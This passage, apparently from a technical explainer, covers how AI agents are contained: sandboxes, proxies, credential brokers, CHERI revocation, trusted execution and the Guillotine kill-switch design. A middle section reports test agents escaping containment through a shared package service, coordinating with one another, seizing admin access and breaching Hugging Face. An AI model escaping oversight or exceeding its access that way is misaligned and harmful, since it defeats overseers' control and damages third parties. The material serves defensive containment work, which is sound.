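After step 3, the program can no longer open the token file by its path. Capsicum can therefore prevent the confused-deputy problem for files, whereas Landlock only reduces the number of files that a confused program can open. But most programs open libraries and settings by name, so developers have to adapt them. Capsicum suits a file converter or a tool server with a narrow job better than an agent's shell, which has to run whatever software a project uses.

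All of these mechanisms depend on the kernel that the agent's code calls. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and a serious flaw in any part the agent can reach may let it bypass the limits.

### Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the machine, with its own files, process list and network interfaces. A file has no path inside the container unless someone has put it there. Bubblewrap, a small Linux tool, runs a single command in such a container. Processes in a container still use the host's kernel and can usually find out details such as its version.

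A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is a program that imitates Linux. It receives the agent's system calls and makes a much smaller set of calls to the real kernel. A virtual machine isolates the agent further by giving it a complete kernel of its own, running on simulated hardware. To reach the host, code in the virtual machine would have to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machine), in a device shared with the host, or in the processor's support for isolation.

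| Mechanism | What a rule can name | What it shares with the host | How to limit a process that is already running | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Files, directories, some network ports | Kernel | The process restricts itself | A check when a program opens a file |
| seccomp | System calls and simple arguments | Kernel | The process restricts itself | A short filter on each system call |
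| Seatbelt | Files, network destinations, other operations | Kernel | The process restricts itself, normally before the command starts | A check on each restricted operation |
| Capsicum | Open descriptors and the operations on each | Kernel | The process enters capability mode | Adapting the program |
| Container | The files, processes and networks inside | Kernel | Restart it inside; the host can then change its network rules | Setting up the container |
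| gVisor | The same as a container | A small part of the kernel's interface | Restart it inside | Slower system calls |
| Virtual machine | Virtual disks, network cards and other devices | Hypervisor and hardware | Restart it inside; the host can then detach devices | Starting a second kernel and giving it memory |
| Outgoing proxy | Host names, or whole requests if it can decrypt them | Only the connection to the proxy | Change the proxy's rules | An extra step for each connection |

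How much an agent slows down depends on its work. When Young and colleagues measured gVisor in 2019, simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and opening a file took 216 times as long. Google has since changed how gVisor handles files, so the file-opening figure is probably out of date. A long calculation makes few system calls and would barely slow down, while a build that opens thousands of small files would slow down the most. Virtual machines used to start too slowly to be practical for a single command, but Amazon designed its Firecracker software to start a small one with about 5 megabytes of extra memory in about 125 milliseconds, which is short compared with the time a model takes to write its next call.

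Anthropic uses three of these designs, according to a company post that Willison quotes. The Claude.ai website runs code under gVisor, Claude Code uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap on the user's machine, and Cowork, the company's desktop agent, uses a full virtual machine. The designs presumably differ because a coding agent has to use the developer's own compilers and files, while a website runs code for many strangers side by side.

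### Proxies for outgoing traffic

File limits don't control where data is sent, so most sandboxes also limit the network. In Claude Code's sandbox, a shell command can reach the network only through a local socket connected to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox (Anthropic). The proxy opens a connection only if the destination is on an allowlist or the user approves it. Because the proxy is a separate program, its rules can change while the command is still running.

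Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a simple proxy can read the name of the destination but not the request. It can allow access to a code-hosting site, but it can't limit that access to particular repositories. A proxy that decrypts traffic can make finer distinctions, but it handles every password and document that passes through. It also becomes part of the trusted computing base, as does any other service that makes connections on the agent's behalf.

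### AgentBound and ceLLMate

AgentBound is a research system for limiting tools that a harness can't supervise. It confines the process that runs an MCP server. A server for looking up train times, for example, could be given access to only one website and no access to the developer's files. The limit would still hold if the server's description misled the model or if the server's code was malicious.

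Confining a whole process gives every request it handles the same access, though one server often handles many different requests. A mail server needs to read mail for some tasks and send it for others, so its process has to keep both kinds of access. Confinement can stop the server from reading the repository, but not from sending a message the user didn't want sent.

ceLLMate works on browser agents, which click and type instead of calling named tools. A rule about clicks would be nearly useless, because the same click can open a menu on one page and delete an account on another. Whatever the agent clicks, though, the browser has to send a web request to have any effect on the site, and the request shows more clearly what the agent is doing. ceLLMate therefore checks requests, using information that the site's developers supply about what each one does.

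Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 saying that the work is done. The agent needs to open the issue and write one comment, but should have no other access to the user's account. Its web requests should therefore be limited to fetching one page and posting to one address. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permission to post should end. Deriving such rules automatically from the user's words remains an open problem. ceLLMate's approach also depends on sites describing their own requests, which they may have little reason to do.

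Zhou and Zhang conclude that the precision of such systems depends on how well a policy maps to the requests and objects they control. For example, a file path may lead to a different file by the time a program opens it. ZTAC, another system in their survey, identifies the target object before deciding whether to allow an operation, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object.

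### Sandboxing in Claude Code and Codex

The two coding agents use similar mechanisms with different defaults:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | Only if someone turns it on | Yes, for commands |
| Where commands can write | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds | Typically the current workspace |
| Network access | Through a proxy, with approval for new domains | Off |
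| Mechanisms | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux |

Codex has a sandbox that determines what a command can do and a separate approval policy that determines when the agent must stop and ask the user, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Users can choose a read-only mode, a mode that allows writing in the workspace, or "danger-full-access", which removes the file and network limits. Windows had no built-in equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap, so OpenAI built a sandbox for it.

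OpenAI allows its own staff to use only the first two modes. Its network policy lets Codex connect to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so a setting that stops shell commands from reading a file doesn't stop the Read tool. Local MCP servers and the scripts that users attach to events run with the user's full access. To restrict all of these together, Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process in a container or in the company's sandbox runtime.

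Some of the defaults favour convenience. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless it is configured to exit. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may propose running it again outside. Claude Code normally asks the user first, but not if a rule already allows the command. Administrators can switch off these retries.

File and network limits also depend on each other. Claude Code lets a user turn off the file limits and keep the network limits, but a command could then widen its own access on the next run by editing a startup script or a settings file that later commands use. If the file limits are on but the network is open, a command could send out anything it can read. By default that can include most of the home directory, because the standard file limits mainly restrict writing.

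The owner of the release agent could run its tests in a sandbox with no network access and a rule against reading the token file. Either restriction alone would block the route to production storage. The route to the main branch would stay open, because the agent posts chat messages through a tool outside the sandbox, and the bot that merges the code runs on another machine.

### What a valid credential can still do

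Suppose the tests do need to upload a build to production storage, so the owner allows connections to the storage service and leaves the token readable. The agent can then overwrite or delete everything in production storage, even though the sandbox is working as intended. A sandbox can block the network route and hide the credential, but once the agent has both, only the service's own rules limit what it does. The proxy can't help much because a harmless upload and a mass deletion go to the same host with the same token.

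*How We Contain Claude*, a commentary on Anthropic's own account, describes a related problem in one of the company's products. The proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's API, which the product needs, but didn't check whose key a request carried. A request with another party's key therefore delivered a user's files to that party's account. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the token issued to the product's virtual machine. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) also reports that the company revised its designs after failures along permitted outgoing routes.

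The release agent's token can write anywhere in production storage. One remedy is a narrower token, if the service offers one. Another is a credential broker, which keeps the secret outside the sandbox, much as a credential wallet does, and performs approved requests itself:

1. The owner moves the deployment token from the test machine to the broker.
2. The agent asks the broker to upload build 3.2 to the release directory.
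3. The broker checks that a current grant covers this operation, build and directory.
4. It adds the token to the request and sends it to the storage service.
5. It returns the result to the agent, without the token.

The owner can now end the agent's access by changing the broker's record, without replacing a token that other programs also use. If someone takes over the test machine, they can make only the requests the broker accepts, and only while it accepts them.

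Brokers differ in what they check. MiniScope, as described in Zhou and Zhang's survey, handles an agent's requests throughout a session without giving it a reusable credential. SUDP ties each approval to a standard description of one operation. Its custodian checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation, so the agent can't use consent for a small upload to make a different request.

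A proxy that adds a token to every request for a given host is easier to install, but it only keeps the token secret, and the agent still has all the access the token gives. The proxy also has to inspect replies, because some services return new credentials in them, and it becomes a valuable target if it holds secrets for many agents.

The damage agents could do is growing. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that Claude now routinely has enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, a level of access the company would have rejected a year earlier. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* gives developers advice similar to that above, recommending virtual machines, separate environments for users who must not share data, and outgoing connections only to approved addresses.

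### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products. The agents got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

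OpenAI's technical report describes the intended isolation. Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container. The agents in these tests had no direct internet connection and were supposed to work independently. They sometimes needed to install software, so their containers could connect to Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted and that many runs shared. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet.

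In the inventory graph, arrows lead from that service, Artifactory, to the internet, because it had its own connection, and to every other agent that used it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they understand that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users apart. Agents could leave messages for each other using only the permissions needed to install a package. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

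| Intended limit | What the agents reached | What OpenAI withdrew or redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work separately | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files | Disabled 311 repositories used for messages, then removed the package service from this environment |
| No direct internet access | The public internet, and other people's exposed credentials | Denied all outgoing connections at first; later allowed a small set of approved destinations |
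| Code stays in its container | Administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and credentials for its cloud services | Removed 22 administrator accounts the models had made, began rebuilding the cluster and required small virtual machines |
| Tests affect only test systems | 41 Hugging Face production servers, production credentials and four private code repositories | Stopped the evaluation and blocked it from running again |

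About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They also used a customer's container on Modal, a cloud platform, and one user's account at another company. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected.

An earlier revocation had not kept agents off the internet. On 5 July, after the package service stopped working, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilt the service without the credential that many runs had shared. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July. OpenAI had revoked the access it had found, but the containers could still connect to the service, which could still connect to the internet.

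The next day, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked it from connecting directly to the internet, but it reached it through the package service. A stronger virtual machine might have prevented the takeover, but it wouldn't have removed the indirect route.

Once outside, the agents used credentials that were already public, including 14 with permission to write to Hugging Face accounts. No sandbox or broker at OpenAI could have protected these credentials, because OpenAI had never held them. OpenAI couldn't revoke them either, so Hugging Face had to cancel the affected ones itself. It had replaced two of them before OpenAI got in touch.

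An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the discovery on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access. In late May, an internal team had noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff responding to another alert decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

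Stopping the model took longer than stopping the evaluation. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the model's family and had locked its weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that the first search had missed.

OpenAI now uses technical controls to keep high-risk work from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service, except for a cache that some tasks need. It enforces network limits both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, so if one fails, the other should still be in place. It is adding controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network boundary. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, and building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

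OpenAI also tested safeguards closer to the model. Using ChatGPT's harness and system prompt could reduce the tendency of OpenAI's models to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. In preliminary tests, a second model that reviews tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These measures could make such an incident much rarer, but a persistent model with thousands of attempts may still find a case they miss, so the network limits have to work without them.

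All the evidence for the redesign comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings about what happened, and Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour from about 1,300 transcripts. Their investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned repairs, and they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication.

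## Enforcement by hardware and physical disconnection

OpenAI's network controls ran outside an agent's virtual machine, so they still blocked direct internet access after the agent took over the machine. Hardware enforcement relies on the same kind of separation, using a circuit to block access regardless of what the restricted software does.

Software often still sets the rule that the circuit enforces, so anyone who can change that software can change the limit. The circuit also usually receives only an address, a device number or a network packet, none of which shows what the access is for.

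### Memory, devices and network cards

Nearly every processor that runs an agent has a memory-management unit (MMU). Programs use virtual addresses, which the MMU translates into physical addresses using tables the kernel writes. The tables divide memory into pages, typically of 4,096 bytes, and record whether the program can read, write or execute each page. If one of the release agent's tests tries to read the harness's memory, the MMU finds no entry that maps to it, so it blocks the access and transfers control to the kernel, which normally ends the test.

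The MMU can't separate two objects on the same page, and its limits fail if a flaw lets the agent's code change the page tables. Each processor core also keeps copies of recent translations, so to withdraw access, the kernel must change the table and then make every core that might hold the old entry discard it.

A network card or graphics processor (GPU) can read and write memory without going through the processor's MMU, so an input-output memory-management unit (IOMMU) checks each device's accesses against a separate set of tables. If an operator gave an agent's virtual machine direct use of a GPU without an IOMMU, software in that machine could use the GPU to read the host's memory. Linux can postpone discarding old IOMMU entries to save time, which may leave a device with access for some milliseconds after the kernel withdraws it.

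Some servers have a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. All traffic between the host and the network passes through the card, and the operator sets the card's filtering rules over a separate management connection. An agent that takes over the host's kernel can rewrite the host's firewall rules but not the card's, as long as the operator has stopped the host from configuring the card. The operator can also cut the host off from the network without logging in to it.

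Such a card can filter by address, port and amount of traffic. It usually can't read encrypted requests, and it has to let through whatever the job needs. OpenAI's test containers needed the package service, so a card would have had to allow connections to it, which would have left the agents' indirect route to the internet open.

### How a CHERI pointer works

A pointer is the value a program uses to refer to a place in memory. On an ordinary processor it is just a number, so a program that calculates the wrong number can reach anything on its memory pages. Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions (CHERI) is a processor design that replaces pointers with capabilities, providing in hardware the unforgeable references that capability systems otherwise build in software.

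The parts of a CHERI pointer appear in a description by Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues (2026), in *PICASSO*. On a 64-bit processor it takes up 128 bits, twice the usual size, plus one hidden bit:

- **Address:** the place the pointer currently refers to.
- **Bounds:** the range of memory it can be used for.
- **Permissions:** the operations it allows, such as reading or writing.
- **Object type:** a field that can seal the pointer, which makes it unusable until an authorised program unseals it.
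- **Validity tag:** the hidden bit, which marks the other 128 bits as a genuine capability.

Suppose the harness has a 1,000-byte test log at addresses 5000 to 5999 and wants a parser to read only the first 200 bytes.

1. The harness derives a read-only pointer with bounds from 5000 to 5199. The processor allows this because the new pointer grants less than the original.
2. The parser reads address 5150. The processor checks the tag, the permissions and the bounds, and returns the byte.
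3. The parser tries to read address 5200. This is out of bounds, so the processor stops it with an exception.
4. The parser tries to widen the bounds to 5999. The processor clears the tag on the result, which makes it useless.
5. The parser writes the exact bits of the original pointer into memory as ordinary data. The processor sets the tag to zero for any ordinary write, so these bits don't work as a pointer either.

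The specification that adds CHERI to RISC-V, an open processor standard, gives software no way to set the tag directly (RISC-V International, 2024). This is the main difference from a macaroon, which works for anyone who has a copy of its bits.

RISC-V International's specification also adopts a principle of intentional use, under which a program with several privileges should specify which one to use. The confused compiler at Tymshare had no way to do this. But CHERI applies the principle only to memory, so a CHERI pointer can't refer to a file on another machine, an email account or a branch of a repository.

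CHERI would be most useful to an agent's owner inside a tool server, because AgentBound can limit the server's process only as a whole. On a CHERI processor, the server could handle each request in a separate compartment that holds pointers only to that request's data. If a malicious document exploited a flaw in the parser, the attack would then expose only the data from that request.

### Why revocation requires a search

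In CHERI, each pointer contains everything the processor needs to check it. CHERI has no forwarding program and no tree of capabilities like seL4's, because looking up a central table on every memory access would slow the processor.

A program can copy a pointer as freely as a number, and no list of the copies exists. Revoking the pointer therefore means finding every copy and clearing its tag. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) lists the places to search, which include registers, the stack, the heap (where programs keep data they create while running), global data and kernel memory.

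Most research on this problem concerns memory that a program has finished with and freed. If the program later reuses that memory for something else, an old pointer would give access to the new contents. Cornucopia, a revocation system for CHERI, prevents this in five steps, as Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues (2024), in *Cornucopia Reloaded*, explain:

1. When the program frees a block of memory, the allocator (the code that hands out memory) puts the block in quarantine instead of reusing it.
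2. The allocator marks the block in a bitmap, which has one bit for every 16 bytes of memory.
3. Once the quarantine exceeds a set size, a quarter of the heap in their tests, the allocator requests a sweep.
4. The kernel examines every page that may contain pointers and clears the tag of any pointer to a marked block.
5. The allocator makes the blocks available again.

The original Cornucopia had to pause the program at the end of each sweep to check its registers and any pages that had changed during the sweep. The newer version, Reloaded, gives each page an epoch number to detect when the program loads a pointer from a page that the current sweep hasn't reached. The processor then interrupts the program, and the kernel sweeps that page immediately. In a test with gRPC, software for calls between servers, this reduced the average pause from 8.7 to 0.3 milliseconds.

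An old pointer keeps working until a sweep removes it. Filardo and colleagues recorded one sweep about every 68 milliseconds in the PostgreSQL database, and one every 1.7 seconds in a program that processes XML documents. Two of their test programs never triggered a sweep, so an old pointer in either one could have worked until the program ended.

They consider the delay tolerable because the block holds only its old contents until the sweep ends. The delay would be less acceptable if an owner had just withdrawn an agent's access to those contents. The owner's software could request a sweep immediately, but sweeps in the gRPC test took about 86 milliseconds, which is too long to repeat for every small change.

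A sweep also removes every pointer to a block, whichever program holds it. CHERI doesn't record which pointer came from which, so the hardware can't cut off the parser while leaving a logging program with access to the same test log. The harness would have to give the parser its own copy of the log or a forwarding program that the harness can switch off.

### What revocation costs

*Cornucopia*, the original 2020 paper, reports an average slowdown of less than 2% and a worst case of 8.9%. Filardo and colleagues found larger slowdowns when they tested Reloaded on Morello, an experimental Arm processor that runs at the speed of an ordinary computer. Their two worst cases were 29.4% and 23.1%. The gRPC server handled 12.8% fewer requests, and its 99th-percentile response time doubled.

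The Morello figures are probably a better guide to a future server, because the earlier system ran on a much slower prototype. Changing an ordinary memory allocator can slow a program about as much as the worst cases on Morello. One program similar to the worst Morello case ran at about half speed with a widely used allocator.

PICASSO, the system that Gülmez and colleagues built, reduces the number of sweeps by bringing back a small central table. Every pointer carries an identifier for the memory block it came from, and the table has one bit for each identifier. When the program frees a block, the allocator changes the bit for that block's identifier, and every copy of the pointer fails the next time the program uses it. Each process's table takes up 256 kilobytes, enough for about two million identifiers. The system sweeps memory only when identifiers run low.

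The comparison used a single-core prototype processor built on a reprogrammable chip. The other system was CheriBSD's allocator, which is based on Reloaded. CheriBSD is a version of FreeBSD for CHERI.

| | CheriBSD's allocator | PICASSO |
|---|---|---|
| Average extra time | 11% | 5% |
| Extra time in the worst case | 268% | 38% |
| Average extra memory | 34% | 8% |
| Sweeps in the worst case | 2,792 | 76 |
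| Sweeps in a test of the database SQLite | 272 | 0 |

The 268% slowdown is larger than a server would likely see, because sweeping and useful work had to share one core. Adding a second core reduced the slowdown to 90%. This is the program that slowed down by 23.1% on Morello with a spare core for sweeping. PICASSO has no comparable test on a full-speed processor. Its circuits add about 5% to the prototype's logic.

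With PICASSO, a program also loses access to memory as soon as the memory is freed. In a standard set of programs with deliberate memory errors, PICASSO caught every use of freed memory, while CheriBSD's allocator in its default setting caught none. That allocator is designed to prevent old pointers from reaching reused memory, so this result doesn't mean it failed to do what it was designed for.

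Researchers haven't settled on one design. *PoisonCap* (2026) marks freed memory with special values instead of using a separate bitmap. *CHERI-D* (2026) uses object identifiers and notes that even a sweep on a spare core slows the rest of the machine by using cache space and memory bandwidth. *FRESCO* (2026) and *CHERI-D Reincarnate* (2026) followed in August and September.

### CHERI chips so far

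The first CHERI products are small chips for embedded devices. SCI Semiconductor received its first chips based on CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for such devices, in early 2026. The chips, named ICENI, run at up to 250 MHz, according to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), whose author co-founded SCI. The company planned to begin mass production in 2026 (CHERIoT, 2025). It raised £5 million for this in September, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026).

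Unlike the larger systems, CHERIoT has a circuit that checks each pointer a program loads from memory against the bitmap of freed blocks. An old pointer in memory therefore stops working as soon as the allocator marks its block as freed, and sweeps serve mainly to make the block safe to reuse.

Others are adding CHERI too. OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project for security chips, has put optional CHERI support on the roadmap for its next design. Cox (2026) reports in *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business* that Codasip, which designs processors for other companies to use, is selling its low-end RISC-V business to concentrate on CHERI and related products.

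RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* scheduled technical approval of the RISC-V standard for August 2025, but a May 2026 copy of the specification still had the status "Stable", which allows limited further changes. The owner of the release agent is unlikely to find CHERI in a rented server soon, though it may appear earlier in the server's security chip or a small controller.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

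A trusted execution environment protects a program from the host it runs on, the reverse of what an MMU does. The processor encrypts the memory of a program or a whole virtual machine and keeps the key from the host's kernel, hypervisor and administrators. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes the aim as keeping data private and unaltered, and computations correct, even on a server the user doesn't control.

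The user also needs evidence that the right program is running in the protected environment. The processor supplies it through attestation. Suppose the release agent's owner wants to keep the deployment token in a credential broker on a rented server:

1. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the broker's code as it loads.
2. The owner's computer sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
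3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the random number with a key whose origin the manufacturer certifies.
4. The owner's computer verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version the owner reviewed.
5. If they match, it sends the deployment token over an encrypted connection that only the broker can read.

The server's administrator can now stop the broker but can't read its token. The owner can also withhold the token from a modified broker.

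None of this limits what the release agent can ask the broker to do. If the broker's policy permits a harmful deployment, a correctly attested broker will carry it out. Running the agent itself in the protected environment wouldn't restrict it either. The fingerprint covers the code that was loaded, so it stays the same when the agent reads a malicious bug report and starts making bad requests. The encryption could also make supervision harder, because the host could no longer inspect the agent's memory.

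In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on memory encryption, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each used a device on the connection between a processor and its memory to access protected data. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on older DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail works on DDR5, so it affects the latest protected virtual machines from Intel and AMD, SecurityWeek reports. It also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation depends on those virtual machines. The parts for the TEE.fail device cost less than $1,000.

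The vendors don't plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because the product isn't meant to prevent physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research, and expected software countermeasures to be expensive.

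A remote attacker, or an agent that controls only software, can't install such a device. The risk comes from people with physical access to the server, including staff of the company that rents it out. Customers often choose these environments so that they don't have to trust that company. Someone who extracted a signing key could also forge attestation reports, and the owner's computer might then send the token to an unprotected machine.

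### Guillotine's separate processors

*Guillotine*, by Mickens, Radway and Netravali, combines several of these methods to contain a model that may be trying to escape. The motive, according to Schneier on Security's *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (2025), is that many proposed AI safety policies have no robust technical means of enforcement.

An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores with the virtual machines it controls. Its work leaves traces in caches and other circuits, and software in a virtual machine can sometimes use them to learn about the hypervisor. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes running the model and the hypervisor on separate cores with separate memory, with no wire that gives the model's cores access to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores can pause a model core, run it one instruction at a time, turn it off or read its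 memory. They can also lock the model core's memory management unit (MMU) so that the model can't add new executable code.

The model has no direct access to devices, including GPUs and network cards. Instead, the hypervisor grants it ports, each of which is a capability for one particular device. To send a message:

1. The model writes its request to a small region of memory that it shares with the hypervisor.
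2. Writing to the port's address interrupts a hypervisor core.
3. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the network card itself.
4. It puts the reply in the shared region and interrupts the model's core.

Every request has to pass through a hypervisor core, so the hypervisor can withdraw a port by refusing the next request to use it. Unlike CHERI, it doesn't have to search for copies of the permission. A circuit limits the rate of interrupts so that the model can't overwhelm the hypervisor with requests.

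Guillotine has six isolation levels:

| Level | What happens to the model | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | It uses its ports under the normal checks | – |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or records more of them | Change the settings |
| Severed | It loses all its ports, but its cores stay on for examination | Restore the ports |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnect and restart |
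| Decapitation | The system damages the cables | Replace the cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or another physical method destroys the equipment | Build a new system |

Seven administrators control the level. Three of them can tighten it, but relaxing it takes five. An attacker who wanted to free the model would therefore have to win over five administrators, and would also need five to block any tightening, since any three who remained could still act. The weakness is that three mistaken or dishonest administrators can shut the model down.

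The hypervisor can make the level stricter by itself but can't relax it. It also exchanges regular heartbeat messages with the administrators' console, and if either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline. An attacker who cuts off the console therefore disconnects the model instead of freeing it from supervision. A faulty cable would also take the system offline, so operators would have to decide how much downtime they could accept.

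Guillotine is a design proposal, with no prototype or measurements. Some parts have precedents. Apple's devices lock executable memory in a similar way, and some existing security modules require several administrators to agree. Mickens and colleagues recommend mathematically verifying their hypervisor, as researchers have done with small kernels such as seL4. Nobody has shown that the parts would work together at the speed a large model needs.

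Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* criticises the design on this point. Edera has a commercial interest because it sells hypervisors for AI workloads, but the concern is reasonable because GPUs do most of a model's computation and every GPU request would go through a hypervisor core. The delay would depend on how much data had to pass through the core. Checking a short command to process data already on the GPU would add little delay, but checking large transfers could be slow.

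Edera also objects that Guillotine relies on a misbehaviour detector that must differ for each kind of model. Mickens and colleagues leave the detector's design open but list it among the components that must work correctly. Without a good detector or an alert administrator, the system may stay at the standard level while the model causes harm.

Edera doubts that the threat is realistic enough to justify measures such as burning down a data centre. The Hugging Face incident has since made concern about escape more credible, though it doesn't show that anyone needs the most extreme measures. It also supports Edera's point that an agent can cause harm through channels it is allowed to use, such as the package service.

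### Cutting the connection

An owner can disconnect a machine without Guillotine, either by having someone pull out its network cable or by using a relay to open the circuit on command. Neither method depends on the machine's own software. Disabling a port on a network switch is quicker to arrange, but it depends on the switch's software and on who can log in to it.

Disconnecting a link stops all its traffic at once, but the machine may have other links, such as a wireless card, a second cable or a management port. The agent may also be running elsewhere, like the model version that OpenAI's first search missed. Physical disconnection therefore needs as complete an inventory as revoking credentials does.

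Turning off the power does more than cutting the network because it also stops work on the machine itself. But it erases the contents of ordinary memory, which investigators may need, and could leave a file half written. Guillotine's severed level keeps the power on for that reason. Both methods also stop everyone else's work on the machine, so operators may hesitate to use them unless high-risk agents have their own machines.

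### Software checks and hardware limits compared

| | Tool checks in the harness | Operating-system limits | Capability processors | Physical disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule can name | Tools, arguments and the approval for a call | Files, processes and network destinations | Ranges of memory and the operations allowed on them | A cable, a machine or a building |
| Who can change it | Whoever controls the policy | The machine's administrator; a process can usually only restrict itself further | A program can narrow its own pointers; the allocator and kernel can revoke them | Anyone who can reach the cable or operate the relay |
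| How fast a withdrawal takes effect | At the next call | At the next connection for a proxy; often only after a restart for file access | After the next sweep, or at the next use with a design like PICASSO | Immediately, once somebody acts |
| What must work correctly | The harness, the operating system and the machine | The kernel and the processor | The processor, the allocator and the parts of the kernel that manage memory | The relay or switch, and the list of other links |
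| What it has no information about | What a shell command does after it starts | The purpose of a permitted request, and what happens on other machines | Files, accounts, messages and tasks | The content of the traffic, and work already accepted elsewhere |

Lower layers generally require the owner to trust less software, but their rules are less specific. For example, a harness can refuse deployment of version 3.2 and allow version 3.1. A network card usually handles only encrypted traffic to the deployment service, which looks much the same for both versions, and a relay that cuts the connection would block both.

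Suppose the deployment service has already queued the release agent's request when the owner finds the fault in version 3.2 and has someone unplug the test machine. The agent can no longer send messages or use the deployment token from that machine, but the queued deployment still goes ahead.

Unplugging the machine may remove the easiest way to stop the deployment. If only the harness on the test machine was set up to cancel requests, its cancellation can no longer reach the deployment service. The owner needs a separate connection to that service, with its own login, to block the job and cancel the token. The owner should test this connection before an emergency, with the agent's machine unplugged.
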